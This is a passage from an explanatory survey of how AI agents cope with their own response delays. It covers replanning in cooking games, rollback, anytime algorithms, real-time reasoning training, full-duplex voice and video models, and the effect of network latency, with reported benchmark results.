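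Before it updates its belief, the agent checks how well the old belief explains the partner's new moves. If the partner were chopping, two steps towards the plates would have a probability of only 0.01. If the probability is below a set threshold, the agent stops its current job and asks the language model for a new one. It checks before updating because the updated belief would explain the steps well, so the agent would see no contradiction. To avoid reacting to every odd step, the agent interrupts itself only if its old belief was confident and stable and the agent hasn't just replanned.

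The main comparison was with ProAgent, another language-model agent. In an open kitchen, the two agents identified the partner's job with 79% and 78% accuracy. But in 41% of decisions, ProAgent understood what its partner was doing and still chose an unsuitable job for itself, compared with 20% for BayesBeliefAgent. The coding agents that ignored what their partners had told them had a similar problem.

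Goel and colleagues also tried other rules for when to replan. These results are from the open kitchen with partners that preferred plating and washing:

| When the agent replans | Average score | Replans per game |
|---|---|---|
| The partner contradicts its estimate | 1,533 | 2 |
| Every ten steps | 1,490 | 43 |
| The partner finishes a job or holds a relevant item | 1,510 | 169 |
| A second language model recommends it | 1,480 | 119 |

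The scores are too close to show that one rule leads to better cooking, but the difference in replans would matter in a real-time game. At four seconds each, two replans take eight seconds and 169 take more than 11 minutes.

All the partners were trained agents with fixed preferences, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works with people. Agents trained by trial and error, without a language model, scored higher in most settings. In a kitchen where the two cooks depended closely on each other, BayesBeliefAgent made little difference. It also chooses from a list of jobs the researchers wrote by hand, and a person may do something not on the list.

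### Prediction and rollback in online games

Game developers have long had to deal with late information about other players. *Server In-game Protocol Design and Optimization* (Bernier, 2001) discussed how to design online shooting games for players with slow connections. Many online fighting games use rollback, a method that doesn't wait for the other player's input to arrive.

As the guide *Rollback Netcode* explains, the game carries on as if the distant player were still pressing the same buttons. If the real input differs, the game restores an earlier state, puts in the correct input and replays the missing frames before it draws the next one. The local player's input takes effect immediately, and the game never cancels it.

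Such a crude prediction works because people change their input less often than it seems. The guide estimates that an active player changes direction about five times a second, so at 60 frames a second, "no change" is correct for about 55 of every 60 frames. If changes were equally likely in every frame, the prediction would hold for three frames in a row 77% of the time, for 12 frames (0.2 seconds) 35% of the time, and almost never for four seconds.

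A slow agent would do better to predict its partner's task than their individual movements. Someone who is chopping will often still be chopping two seconds later, even if their hands have moved many times. BayesBeliefAgent relies on a similar assumption when it keeps its plan until the partner's behavior contradicts it.

Rewinding is harder to copy. *Explaining how fighting games use delay-based and rollback netcode* notes that the game must be able to load an earlier state and simulate forward from it. GGPO, a toolkit for adding rollback to games, also requires that the same inputs always produce the same result, according to its documentation on Rust Digger. A real kitchen meets neither condition. Burned soup, for example, can't be returned to an earlier state. Even in a simulated kitchen, undoing four seconds would erase some of the person's work.

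An agent can still use part of the method if it acts on guesses only when the action is easy to reverse. For example, if the person will probably leave the soup to the agent, its cook could walk towards the plates, then look again before picking one up.

### Checking before committing

An agent that can't rewind has to catch its mistakes before it acts. The general rule is to check, just before carrying out an action, that the conditions it depends on still hold:

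```
plan = think(observe())              # slow
for action in plan:
    now = observe()                  # fast
    if conditions_hold(action, now):
        carry_out(action)
    else:
        take_safe_action()
        make a new plan
```

Before plating a soup, the agent would check that it is still in the pot and that nobody else is bringing a plate. DPT-Agent's rules for the burger kitchen already include such checks. The trip-booking agent would check the couple's calendar again just before paying.

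The check has to be much faster than the planning. In the earlier illustration, where something relevant changes every five seconds on average, a plan that took four seconds to make has a 45% chance of still being valid. If the agent confirms the plan's conditions 0.1 seconds before acting, there is a 98% chance that they still hold when it acts.

But a check that stops a bad action doesn't supply a good one. In the same illustration, 55% of the plans fail the check, and the agent has to think for another four seconds after each failure, so it needs about nine seconds on average to produce a plan that passes. If it thinks for ten seconds at a time, the average rises to about 74 seconds. A slow agent that checks carefully may therefore do very little unless it has something useful to fall back on, such as PACT-VLA's other candidates or the fast part of a two-speed agent.

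The designer also has to decide how strict the check should be. If any change in the kitchen cancels the plan, the agent will abandon good plans over irrelevant changes, such as its partner moving an onion. A check that is too narrow, such as one that tests only whether the soup is still in the pot, will miss changes that matter, and the agent will go to fetch the soup even if its partner is already at the pot with a plate.

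## How long should an agent think before it acts?

An agent can allow for its own delay, and it can also choose how long to think. Thinking longer can produce a better plan, but the plan will be more outdated when it is ready. Researchers worked out much of the theory behind this choice in the 1980s and 1990s for planning programs and medical software. The theory is harder to apply to language models because most of them produce nothing usable until they have finished reasoning.

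### Answers that improve with time

In *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, Dean and Boddy (1988) describe a robot beside a conveyor belt. Someone behind a partition puts objects on the belt at irregular intervals, and the robot has to classify each one before it reaches the end. The longer the robot analyzes an object's image, the more likely it is to classify the object correctly. It sometimes has plenty of time, but it has less when several objects arrive close together.

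Dean and Boddy proposed that such a robot should use anytime algorithms. These can stop at any moment and still return an answer, and the answer gets better in a predictable way the longer they run. A route planner that finds any path first and then keeps shortening it works like this. They plotted an answer's value against thinking time in what they called a performance profile. Two of the shapes they described matter most here:

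- **One-shot improvement:** the answer is worth nothing until the program finishes, then has its full value.
- **Diminishing returns:** the answer improves from the start, but each extra second adds less than the one before.

When additional thinking time brings diminishing returns, a robot can divide its time among several decisions by giving each slice to the decision that would improve most, among those whose deadlines haven't passed. If one more second would raise the chance of classifying object A correctly by 5 percentage points and object B by 20, the robot works on object B.

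*Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys ways to manage systems that combine several anytime algorithms. Some programs, called contract algorithms, can trade time for quality only if their running time is set at the start. *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* (Zilberstein et al., 1999) shows how to run these programs in sequence so that the whole system can be interrupted. One simple way is to run the program for 1 second, then again for 2, 4 and 8. If the system is interrupted just before the last run ends at 15 seconds, it still has the answer from the 4-second run.

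### The value of a little more thinking

An agent with an anytime algorithm can stop whenever it likes, but it still has to decide when. Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, argued that it should weigh the expected benefits of more computation against the costs. In the simplest case, according to Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and action under scarce resources*, the calculation is a subtraction:

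value of computation = expected gain from a better action − cost of the extra computation

Suppose a cook could act now and expect to earn 10 points. Another second of thought would raise that to 12, but the delay would subtract 1, so the cook should think for that second and gain 1 point overall. If the next second of thought would add only half a point and the delay would subtract another point, the cook should act without waiting any longer.

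Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this idea into a general theory in work that includes *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). As *Learning to select computations* (2017) summarizes it, the agent treats each possible computation as an option and acts as soon as no computation has a positive value.

Calculating that value exactly can take much of the time the agent is trying to save, so programs often estimate only whether one more computation would be worthwhile. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) explain in *Selecting Computations* that this shortcut tends to stop too early, because changing a decision often takes more than one computation. For example, a cook who is about to chop might switch to serving only if the soup is ready and nobody else has a plate. Neither check alone would change the decision, so a one-step rule gives each a value of zero, even though the two together could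 save the soup.

Hay and colleagues also proved a limit on how much an ideal agent computes when each computation lowers its score by a fixed amount. On average, the number of computations can't exceed the value of perfect information divided by that amount. If perfect information would add 5 points and each computation subtracts half a point, an ideal agent averages at most ten computations. In an unlucky case, though, it may be right to keep computing until it has lost more points than the decision is worth, because each new result leaves the options as closely matched as before.

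### Protos: deciding when to treat a patient

*Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (Horvitz and Rutledge, 1991) applied the theory to medical emergencies in a program called Protos. As Protos refined the probability of a diagnosis, it repeatedly calculated whether further analysis was worth the delay. The paper measured the harm from delay in micromorts, each a one-in-a-million chance of death.

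In one simulated case, a patient had very low blood pressure and a racing heart. The cause was either heart failure, which calls for removing fluid from the body, or low blood volume, which calls for adding it. Either treatment could kill a patient with the other condition. In one version of the case, the value of correctly treating heart failure fell with time as e^(−0.001t). Protos analyzed that version for 115 seconds and recommended treatment for heart failure.

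The researchers then lowered the patient's blood pressure, which made the value fall eight times as fast, as e^(−0.008t). Protos made the same recommendation after 30 seconds.

In many cases, Protos did best by acting after only a small part of the analysis. But greater urgency didn't always mean less thinking. Delay also changes how sure a doctor needs to be before choosing a treatment, and sometimes this threshold moved with the probability estimate, so the decision stayed unclear for longer. In other cases, looking one step ahead kept making more analysis seem worthwhile, even as the expected value of acting fell.

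### An illustration: the best thinking time

A simple formula shows how the best thinking time depends on the speed of the world. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that after t seconds of thinking, a plan's quality is 1 − e^(−kt), so it improves quickly at first and then more slowly. The chance that the plan is still valid is e^(−ct), where c is the average number of relevant changes per second. If an invalid plan is worth nothing, the expected value is

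V(t) = (1 − e^(−kt)) × e^(−ct)

At the best moment to stop, the gain from further thinking exactly equals the loss from the plan going out of date:

k × e^(−kt) = c × (1 − e^(−kt))

Solving for t gives the best thinking time:

t = (1/k) × ln(1 + k/c)

With k = 1 per second and one change every five seconds (c = 0.2), as in the earlier illustration of plans going out of date, the agent should think for 1.79 seconds. With one change per second (c = 1), it should think for 0.69 seconds.

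| Thinking time | Expected value, c = 0.2 | Expected value, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 0.69 s | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 1.79 s | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| 4 s | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| 10 s | 0.14 | under 0.01 |

At c = 0.2, any thinking time between 1 and 3 seconds gives at least 88% of the best value, so the agent doesn't need to find the best time exactly. But a large error does much more harm, especially in the faster world, where thinking for four seconds loses more than 90% of the best value.

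Under these assumptions, the best thinking time is also never longer than 1/c, the average time between changes. If the world changes every five seconds on average, an agent should not think for more than five seconds at a time, however hard the problem is.

Faster hardware lets an agent answer sooner and think more. If k rises from 1 to 4 because the same model runs four times as fast, the best thinking time at c = 0.2 falls from 1.79 to 0.76 seconds. The agent does 70% more reasoning in that shorter time, and the expected value rises from 0.58 to 0.82.

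The formula includes only the loss from an outdated plan. If a person is also standing idle, and each second of waiting adds a loss of 0.1 on the same scale, the best thinking time at c = 0.2 drops from about 1.8 to 1.3 seconds. A designer would have to estimate all these rates, and they change during a task.

### Trading and fighting

A designer can also shorten response time by using a smaller model or less precise arithmetic. Kang and colleagues tested this trade-off in two tasks, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

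The first task was a trading simulation based on second-by-second prices for Nvidia and Amazon shares on August 5, 2024. When a gap opened between buying and selling prices, the agents had to decide whether to trade, and those that answered faster got better prices. The second was the video game Street Fighter, where each action takes about 200 milliseconds.

Kang and colleagues built a system called FPX to adjust the models' speed in small steps. A computer can usually store a model's numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 with almost no loss of quality, which can make the model up to twice as fast. Using 4 bits can make it up to four times as fast, but often ruins its answers. FPX therefore uses 4 bits for only some of the model's layers:

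1. It runs the model at 16 bits on sample text and records the output of each layer that multiplies matrices.
2. It recalculates each layer's output at 4 bits, one layer at a time.
3. It measures the difference between the two outputs as a share of the 16-bit output.
4. It switches the layers with the smallest differences to 4 bits and keeps the others at 8.

Switching any layer saves about the same amount of time, so FPX only needs to compare the errors. The designer chooses what share of the layers to switch. The table shows the results for the best model in each task. The win rate is against the same 3-billion-parameter model at 16 bits.

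| Layers at 4 bits | Trading, 14 billion: response time | Daily return | Street Fighter, 3 billion: response time | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 801 ms | 23.1% | 222 ms | 72.5% |
| 20% | 713 ms | 26.5% | 207 ms | 77.5% |
| 30% | – | – | 200 ms | 80.0% |
| 40% | 623 ms | 12.9% | 192 ms | 62.5% |
| 60% | 558 ms | 0% | 178 ms | 12.5% |

In both trading and Street Fighter, slight compression helped, but heavy compression severely hurt performance. The best setting differs because the two tasks depend differently on speed and decision quality. In trading, a poor decision loses money however quickly the agent makes it. A 7-billion-parameter model answered in less than half the time of the 14-billion one at the same precision, but lost money at every setting reported. Street Fighter needs less strategy, so a small model with good examples in its prompt can choose adequate moves. But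 answering in much less than 200 milliseconds brings no benefit, because the game can't carry out actions any faster. The smallest model answered in 142 milliseconds but did worse than the 3-billion one because it chose poor moves.

The tests are too small to support exact settings. The trading results cover one day and two shares. Each pair of models played 40 matches of Street Fighter, so the difference between 72.5% and 80% is three matches. FPX also sets the precision in advance, so the agent can't spend more time on hard decisions than on easy ones.

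### Why cutting a model's reasoning short fails

Budget forcing, a common way to get a reasoning model to answer in time, lets the model reason up to a set number of tokens and then makes it answer. In Wen and colleagues' three games, DeepSeek-R1 with a 4,000-token limit averaged a score of 0.01 at medium difficulty, compared with 0.39 for the reactive agent built on DeepSeek-V3.

DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason at length, and the early part of its reasoning often contains no decision. In one example from Freeway, the model restates the rules and the goal several times before it works out where any car will be. In Dean and Boddy's terms, its reasoning is closer to one-shot improvement than to an anytime algorithm. Wen and colleagues found that the model took useful actions mostly when its reasoning happened to fit within the limit, and that it usually did nothing when they cut its reasoning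 off.

Whether the shortened DeepSeek-R1 fails depends on the task and the token limit. With 8,000 tokens in medium-difficulty Overcooked, it scored 0.66, compared with 0.37 for DeepSeek-V3. But in Freeway it still scored zero.

Giving the model its budget in advance doesn't help enough. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash has a built-in setting for this, but the model often exceeded the budget. In the game Freeway at medium difficulty, with the budget equal to the update interval, it scored 0.76 at 16,000 tokens per update and 0.09 at 8,000. With thinking switched off, it scored 0.12 regardless of the update interval.

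### Learning in a world that does not wait

In November 2026, Schneider and colleagues introduced real-time reasoning training (RRT), in which a model learns from attempts where the clock keeps running while it thinks. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on the games Frogger and Snake. The model played from each starting position eight times, and the training made it more likely to repeat its actions from the more successful attempts.

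The game clock counted tokens, as in Wen and colleagues' tests, but it ran much faster. The game updated once every 50 to 400 tokens, or every 1 to 8 seconds at 20 milliseconds per token. RRT combines three techniques.

If a model steers a frog through traffic in real time and waits too long, the frog gets hit by a car and the model earns nothing. The model can therefore learn from its rewards when a delay is harmful and when it has time to think. In ordinary training, it would earn the same reward however long it took.

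**New observations during reasoning.** A model usually receives a new observation only after it acts. Here, each time the game updates, the program adds the new state to the model's working text. Suppose a car approaches while the model is reasoning that the lane above its frog is clear. The model receives the new board before it finishes reasoning, so it can keep the frog where it is. Dean and Boddy had considered a robot that could use only the information available when it started to think, so it had to choose between fresh information and more thinking time. Adding observations during reasoning eases that tradeoff.

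**Gradually increasing time pressure.** Training starts with 1,600 tokens per update and shortens the interval every 40 training steps until it reaches the target after 640 steps. The interval at step n is

interval = 1,600 × ρ^floor(n/40), where ρ = (target/1,600)^(40/640)

For a target of 50 tokens, ρ is about 0.81, so each change cuts the interval by about a fifth. Halfway through training, the model has about 280 tokens per update, so it first learns to play well with time to reason and then learns to do so faster.

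### How much each technique helped

Schneider and colleagues added the techniques one at a time in Snake. They trained the model on three versions of the game, including one where the snake had to eat five pieces of food while avoiding boulders. They tested it on a fourth version, where the snake had to eat numbered pieces in order. The table shows the average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, at three speeds.

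| Training | Trained tasks: 200 tokens | 100 tokens | 50 tokens | New task: 200 tokens | 100 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock stopped | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Real-time attempts | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Plus new observations during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Plus gradual time pressure | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

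Training with the clock running helped most at the highest speed, where it raised the reward on the trained tasks from 0.02 to 0.55. New observations helped most when the model had 200 tokens per update, perhaps because it had enough time to use them. On the trained tasks, introducing time pressure gradually helped more at higher speeds, and it raised the reward from 0.60 to 0.85 at 50 tokens per update.

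But on the new task at 50 tokens, gradual pressure added only 0.03. Some of what the model learned about playing fast may therefore have been specific to the tasks it had practiced. The researchers also added the techniques in only one order, so the table doesn't show how well gradual pressure would work without the new observations.

### Comparison with budgets and two-speed agents

Schneider and colleagues compared RRT with a version of budget forcing called S1. They trained the S1 model with its reasoning limited to the update interval, whereas the DeepSeek-R1 agent was not trained with its limit. They also tested AgileThinker, in which a fast model reads a slow model's unfinished reasoning. For both games, the table shows how much reward each agent lost when the interval fell from 400 to 50 tokens, and its average reward on the new tasks across all speeds.

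| Agent | Loss on trained tasks | Loss on new tasks | Average reward on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRT | 18% | 31% | 83% |
| Trained with a reasoning budget (S1) | 43% | 54% | 61% |
| AgileThinker | 60% | 52% | 18% |

At 400 tokens per update, S1 did about as well as RRT, so training can recover much of the performance that a model loses when it is subjected to budget forcing without preparation. But a fixed budget sets the same limit for every move, while RRT lets the model keep reasoning across several updates when it is safe to wait and act early when it isn't.

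Even at the highest speed, the models trained to reason in real time did at least as well as one trained to answer without reasoning. RRT led that model by an average of 33 percentage points on the trained tasks. Brief reasoning can therefore be worthwhile in a fast game if the model has learned to use it.

The comparison with AgileThinker is less even. Both parts of that agent used the model trained with the clock stopped. The agent also had only 50 tokens per update, compared with at least 4,000 in Wen and colleagues' tests. The result shows that, at these speeds, running two parts side by side doesn't make up for a lack of real-time training. Nobody has reported testing AgileThinker with a fast model trained under time pressure, so it isn't known how well that combination would work.

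### Acting too late and acting wrongly

The agents' failures in Frogger show what RRT changes. Schneider and colleagues distinguished real-time errors, where the game moves on before the agent acts, from logic errors, where the agent chooses a bad action. In the new task, the frog had to cross the road and then return to its starting point.

| Training | Tokens per update | Failed by acting too late | Failed by choosing badly | Won |
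|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock stopped | 400 | 50.8% | 0% | 49.2% |
| Clock stopped | 50 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| S1 | 400 | 0% | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| S1 | 50 | 0% | 75.8% | 24.2% |
| RRT | 400 | 3.4% | 2.0% | 94.6% |
| RRT | 50 | 19.0% | 11.7% | 69.3% |

The model trained with the clock stopped never chose a fatal move, but at the highest speed it never acted in time. S1's budget ensured that it always acted in time, but its reasoning was often too short to avoid the cars. RRT could make either error, but it won far more often at 50 tokens per update. At 400 tokens, S1 won slightly more games than RRT, so RRT's flexibility gave it no advantage on this task when there was plenty of time.

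### Limits of the training

The experiments cover one fairly small model and two grid games with a few simple actions. The new tasks are variations on those games, so they don't show that the model can judge time pressure in an unfamiliar setting. The clock also counts only generated tokens, leaving out network delays and the time needed to read each new observation. Schneider and colleagues apparently trained a separate model for each target speed, but the pace of shared work can change from moment to moment.

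The agent also had no partner in either game. Its reward depended only on how well it played, so training did not encourage it to avoid pauses that would confuse or delay another person.

Training with people would be difficult because the method needs control over the speed of the world. Schneider and colleagues point out that developers can't control this in the physical world. A simulated partner could start slowly and speed up over 640 training steps, but a person couldn't realistically cook at a small fraction of their normal speed. Developers would probably have to train the agent with simulated partners first, then test whether it had learned when it could keep a real person waiting without causing problems.

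## Can a model listen, watch and respond at the same time?

Unlike most language models, Schneider and colleagues' model received new observations while it was still reasoning. A few systems from 2026 similarly keep receiving speech and video of what a person is doing while answering. In their developers' tests, these systems start replying sooner than earlier voice systems and handle interruptions better. But almost all the tests involve conversation or comments on a video, not work in which the model and a person act on the same things.

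### Why a model misses what happens while it answers

A language model computes each new token from the tokens before it. In an ordinary chat program, those tokens are the conversation so far and the part of the answer the model has already written. If the person adds something while the model is answering, the program either holds it back until the answer is complete or cuts the answer off and starts again. *Interaction Models*, a May 2026 announcement from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes the model's perception as frozen while it is answering.

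Listening and responding at the same time rarely matters in a typed chat, but in a spoken one the system first has to work out when the person has finished. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes two older designs. The original ChatGPT Voice chained three models: one turned speech into text, a language model wrote a reply, and a third read it aloud. Its successor, Advanced Voice Mode, reduced the delay by processing sound in a single model, but it still waited for the person's turn to end.

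A small separate program, the turn detector, decides when the person has finished speaking, usually by listening for silence. The OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that the detector cuts the person off if it guesses too soon and makes the system feel slow if it guesses too late. A detector that waits for 0.7 seconds of silence adds 0.7 seconds to every reply and still interrupts anyone who stops for a full second to think. The language model may be much better at judging whether a sentence is complete, but it doesn't start until the detector has decided.

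A speech detector also can't react to anything other than speech. Thinking Machines Lab notes that if someone asks a system that relies on one to count their push-ups, it might say "Sure thing!" and then stay silent, because nobody speaks again to trigger a response.

### How the interaction model works

The alternative is a full-duplex model. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* explains that the term comes from telecommunications. It means that both sides can send and receive at once, as on a telephone call. A walkie-talkie isn't full-duplex, because a person holding down the talk button can't hear the other side.

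Thinking Machines Lab built a full-duplex model for sound, video and text, which it calls an interaction model. The model reads and writes a single sequence in which short slices of input and output alternate:

```
in 1 | out 1 | in 2 | out 2 | in 3 | out 3 | ...
```

1. The software collects 200 milliseconds of sound, video and text and adds them to the sequence.
2. The model generates 200 milliseconds' worth of output, which can be speech, text or silence.
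3. The next slice of input follows, whether or not the model is in the middle of a sentence.
4. If a request needs longer reasoning or a tool such as web search, the interaction model passes the whole conversation to a background model and keeps talking and listening.
5. The background model sends back results as it produces them, and the interaction model brings them up when they suit what the person is doing.

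If a person says "no, the other pan" while the model is speaking, the model receives the first of those words in the next slice and can change what it says next. The sequence also includes silence, so the model can track elapsed time. The division of labor resembles that of the two-speed agents in cooking games, except that here the fast part also decides when to speak.

The design requires the model to finish each slice before the next one arrives. A model that took 250 milliseconds per slice would finish the first minute of a conversation 15 seconds late and fall further behind after that. Standard software for running language models also wastes time on setup when it receives many tiny inputs, so the lab keeps each session's sequence in the graphics card's memory and adds every new slice to the end.

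### The interaction model's results

The lab compared its model, TML-Interaction-Small, with commercial voice models current in spring 2026. Turn-taking latency is the time between the end of the person's turn and the start of the reply. The interactivity score comes from FD-bench v1.5, which plays recorded speech to the model and tests whether it reacts correctly to interruptions, short acknowledgments such as "mm-hmm", background speech and remarks meant for somebody else. The last column gives scores on Audio MultiChallenge, which measures how well the models reason and follow instructions in spoken conversations.

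| Model | Turn-taking latency | Interactivity | Reasoning and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TML-Interaction-Small | 0.40 s | 77.8 | 43.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal reasoning | 0.57 s | 54.3 | 26.8% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 0.59 s | 48.3 | 34.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high reasoning | 0.94 s | 45.5 | 36.1% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.0, minimal reasoning | 1.18 s | 46.8 | 37.6% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.0, highest reasoning | 1.63 s | 47.8 | 48.5% |
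| Qwen 3.5 Omni Plus Realtime | 2.14 s | 39.0 | – |

TML-Interaction-Small started its replies only 0.17 seconds sooner than the fastest competitor but led by 23.5 points on interactivity, so its main advantage was in judging when to speak rather than in speed. For both GPT-Realtime-2.0 and Gemini, more reasoning raised the score in the last column by about 10 points but added roughly 0.4 seconds to the response time.

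Continuous perception did not help in every test. In one, someone performs an action on camera and asks a question about it. TML-Interaction-Small answered 54% of these questions correctly, and five of the six competing entries did better, scoring up to 59%. The spoken question marks when to answer, so a turn-based model is at little disadvantage in this test.

Thinking Machines Lab also wrote or adapted tests in which a model must judge when to speak from the clock or the video alone. The tasks include reminding someone to breathe every four seconds, counting repetitions of an exercise aloud, and saying "start" and "stop" as an action begins and ends. The lab reports that the commercial models stayed silent or gave wrong answers. These tests fairly demonstrate what turn-based systems can't do, but the lab chose them to show off its own model's strengths.

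### What continuous interaction costs

TML-Interaction-Small has 276 billion parameters but uses only 12 billion of them for each token, which keeps it fast. The lab had trained larger models and expected them to interact better, but they were too slow to run within the time limit. Long sessions were also difficult because continuous sound and video quickly fill the model's working memory. The system also performs much worse on a poor connection.

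In May, Thinking Machines Lab promised a limited preview of its interactive system within months, followed by a wider release and larger models later in 2026. As of early December, neither the wider release nor a larger interaction model seems to have appeared. In July, the lab released a general-purpose model with 975 billion parameters. *Inkling* (2026), the lab's announcement of that model, mentions the interactive system only as something the lab had "previewed".

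OpenAI was the first to put a full-duplex model into a widely used product. GPT-Live replaced the standard voice mode in ChatGPT from July 8, 2026. It decides many times a second whether to speak, listen, pause, interrupt or use a tool, and it passes harder questions to a separate reasoning model. At launch, it could not be combined with video or screen sharing, so it could not see what the user was working on.

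Uberti and Malkani describe how the company dealt with some of the same difficulties. When a conversation outgrows the model's memory, a second copy of the model loads a shortened version of the history while the first copy keeps talking, and the system then switches to the second copy without a pause. To save time on hard questions, the system loads the conversation into the reasoning model when the session starts, before that model is needed. The voice model can fill a short wait by talking, but Uberti and Malkani acknowledge that it can't hide an arbitrarily long one.

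They also rewrote the software that carries the sound. The new version delivers 95% of audio frames at least as smoothly as the old version delivered its median frame. This improvement in the worst cases matters more here than in a turn-based system, because a single late frame can cause an audible gap.

OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reports that GPT-Live-1 scored 30 percentage points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1 on Full Duplex Bench, which covers pauses, interruptions and turn-taking. Speak, a language-teaching company, found that GPT-Live-1 interrupted learners almost 80% less often than earlier turn-based systems. Learners often pause to search for words, so they probably gain more than most users from a system that doesn't treat silence as the end of a turn. Neither OpenAI nor Thinking Machines Lab has reported testing its model directly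 against the other's.

### A model that watches

JoyAI-VL-Interaction, developed at the Chinese retailer JD.com, started from video instead of speech. The model has about 8 billion parameters, few enough to run on local hardware, and separate programs convert speech to text and back. *JoyAI-VL-Interaction* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as choosing every second whether to stay silent, respond, or delegate the problem to a background model.

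The model was trained on more than 4 million video clips, with the right action labeled for each second. Most of the labels are silence. A model trained only on examples of good remarks would tend to talk all the time. If a pan catches fire in the video, the label changes from silence to a warning at that second, so the model learns when to speak as well as what to say.

A one-second step, five times as long as Thinking Machines Lab's slice, is fast enough for warning someone about a fire but too slow for handing over a hot pan. Both systems still have an advantage over repeated polling. According to Yao and colleagues, the public documentation for the technology behind Doubao, a Chinese AI assistant, describes an application that periodically requests an analysis from the model when nobody is speaking. An event between two requests goes undetected until the second.

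In six everyday scenarios, human raters preferred JoyAI-VL-Interaction to Doubao's video-call assistant in 77.6% of comparisons and to Gemini's in 87.9%. It won every comparison that involved monitoring and alerts. The choice of scenarios partly explains these large margins, since the other two products mainly answer questions. The raters judged both the quality and timing of responses, so the percentages don't show how much of the preference was due to timing.

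### How well current models time their actions

*DUPLEXACT*, published in October 2026, is a broader test of conversational timing by researchers outside the companies that make the leading voice models. Dong, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 4,691 short cases from casual conversations, meetings, interviews and customer service. Slightly more than half of the cases came from recordings of real people, and the researchers generated the rest.

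They defined eight actions and ran two checks on each. The first was whether the model did the right thing at the right moment, and the second was whether what it did next fit the reason for the action. The table shows results for the first check. The four closed models are Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, GPT-Realtime-2.1, Grok Voice and Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash-Realtime.

| What the model should do | Four closed models | Best open model |
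|---|---|---|
| Wait while the person pauses | 89–100% | 98% |
| Ignore speech that isn't meant for it | 69–99% | 99% |
| Start its reply on time | 28–41% | 65% |
| Give a brief sign of listening | 0–4% | 31% |
| Stop when interrupted | 100% | 99% |
| Keep talking through a remark that doesn't call for a stop | 57–73% | 92% |
| Interrupt when necessary | 0–9% | 68% |
| Resume after an interruption | 78–97% | 61% |

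The closed models are therefore good at staying quiet but poor at choosing when to speak. Despite their perfect score for stopping, they took between 1.6 and 2.4 seconds on average to fall silent. An agent guiding someone at a stove would keep talking for that long after the person said "wait".

On average across the models, they replied on time in 61% of cases where they should have waited before replying, but in only 8% of cases where they should have replied immediately. Dong and colleagues suggest that the models have learned one habitual pause instead of adapting their timing to the conversation.

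Interrupting is the most relevant of these actions to safety, and some test cases involve hazards at home or in a car. Moshi, an open model, interrupted in 68% of the cases where it should have, but never with an appropriate message. A model that interrupts often will sometimes do so at the right moment by chance.

The second check also showed that the sound the models received while speaking had little effect on what they said. When a person's remark called for a shorter answer, the models correctly kept talking in 85% of cases, but shortened the answer in only 4.5% of those. When a remark called for a simpler answer, they correctly kept talking in 89% of cases, but simplified the answer in only 5.7% of those.

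The closed models' results may be weaker evidence about full-duplex models than the paper's title suggests. Dong and colleagues count all four as full-duplex, but Thinking Machines Lab describes today's commercial real-time services as turn-based models with detectors attached. If the lab is right, the detectors cause some of the late replies. The study did not include GPT-Live or TML-Interaction-Small, which might do better.

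The test also didn't involve a live person. For half the actions, the models heard a fixed recording. For the others, a language model chose when to play a recorded remark, but it checked the conversation only once a second, which is coarse for a study of timing.

### How much of the delay comes from the network

All these measurements depend on the connection between the person and the model. In July 2026, Liu, Li and Qiu (2026), in *The Model in the Middle*, measured how long MiniCPM-o 4.5, an open full-duplex model, took to react when a user interrupted it with a new question about what the camera showed. They used the model's public demonstration software and made the connection progressively worse:

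| Connection | Bandwidth | Network round trip | Variation in delay | Time to react |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 20 Mbps | 20 ms | 0 ms | 543 ms |
| Constrained | 10 Mbps | 40 ms | 5 ms | 687 ms |
| Limited | 5 Mbps | 80 ms | 10 ms | 1,203 ms |
| Bad | 2.5 Mbps | 160 ms | 20 ms | 5,041 ms |

On the good connection, the round trip accounts for only a small part of the half-second delay. The bad connection adds 4.5 seconds, which is about 89% of its total delay, but only 140 milliseconds of that comes from a longer round trip. Sound and video probably piled up because the connection could not carry them as fast as the camera and microphone produced them.

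A bad connection mainly spoils the picture and sound on a video call between two people, but on a call with a model it also changes what the model says. When the user interrupts, the model keeps answering the old question until the interruption arrives, and those sentences then travel back over the same slow connection.

Liu, Li and Qiu are building a system called CONFLUX to reduce this. It lowers video quality before speech quality, and its server processes urgent input, such as an interruption, first. At the user's end, it adjusts how much of a reply to collect before playing it. Playing the first piece at once gives the fastest response but risks gaps if the next piece is late.

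In a first test, CONFLUX cut the time to the first response from 1.77 to 1.39 seconds on the best of four connections, and by 74% on the worst, where the original software took 5.41 seconds. The test used one model on one graphics card and compared CONFLUX with demonstration software that nobody had tuned for bad connections. A commercial service would probably gain less.

Distance and session startup also add delays. OpenAI's trial with live traffic showed that sending a conversation to a faraway data center slowed it at several points, so the company moved the models closer to users. Uberti and Malkani also cut the round trips needed to open a connection from six to one. At 80 milliseconds per round trip, that saves 0.4 seconds, but only once per conversation.

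### From conversation to shared work

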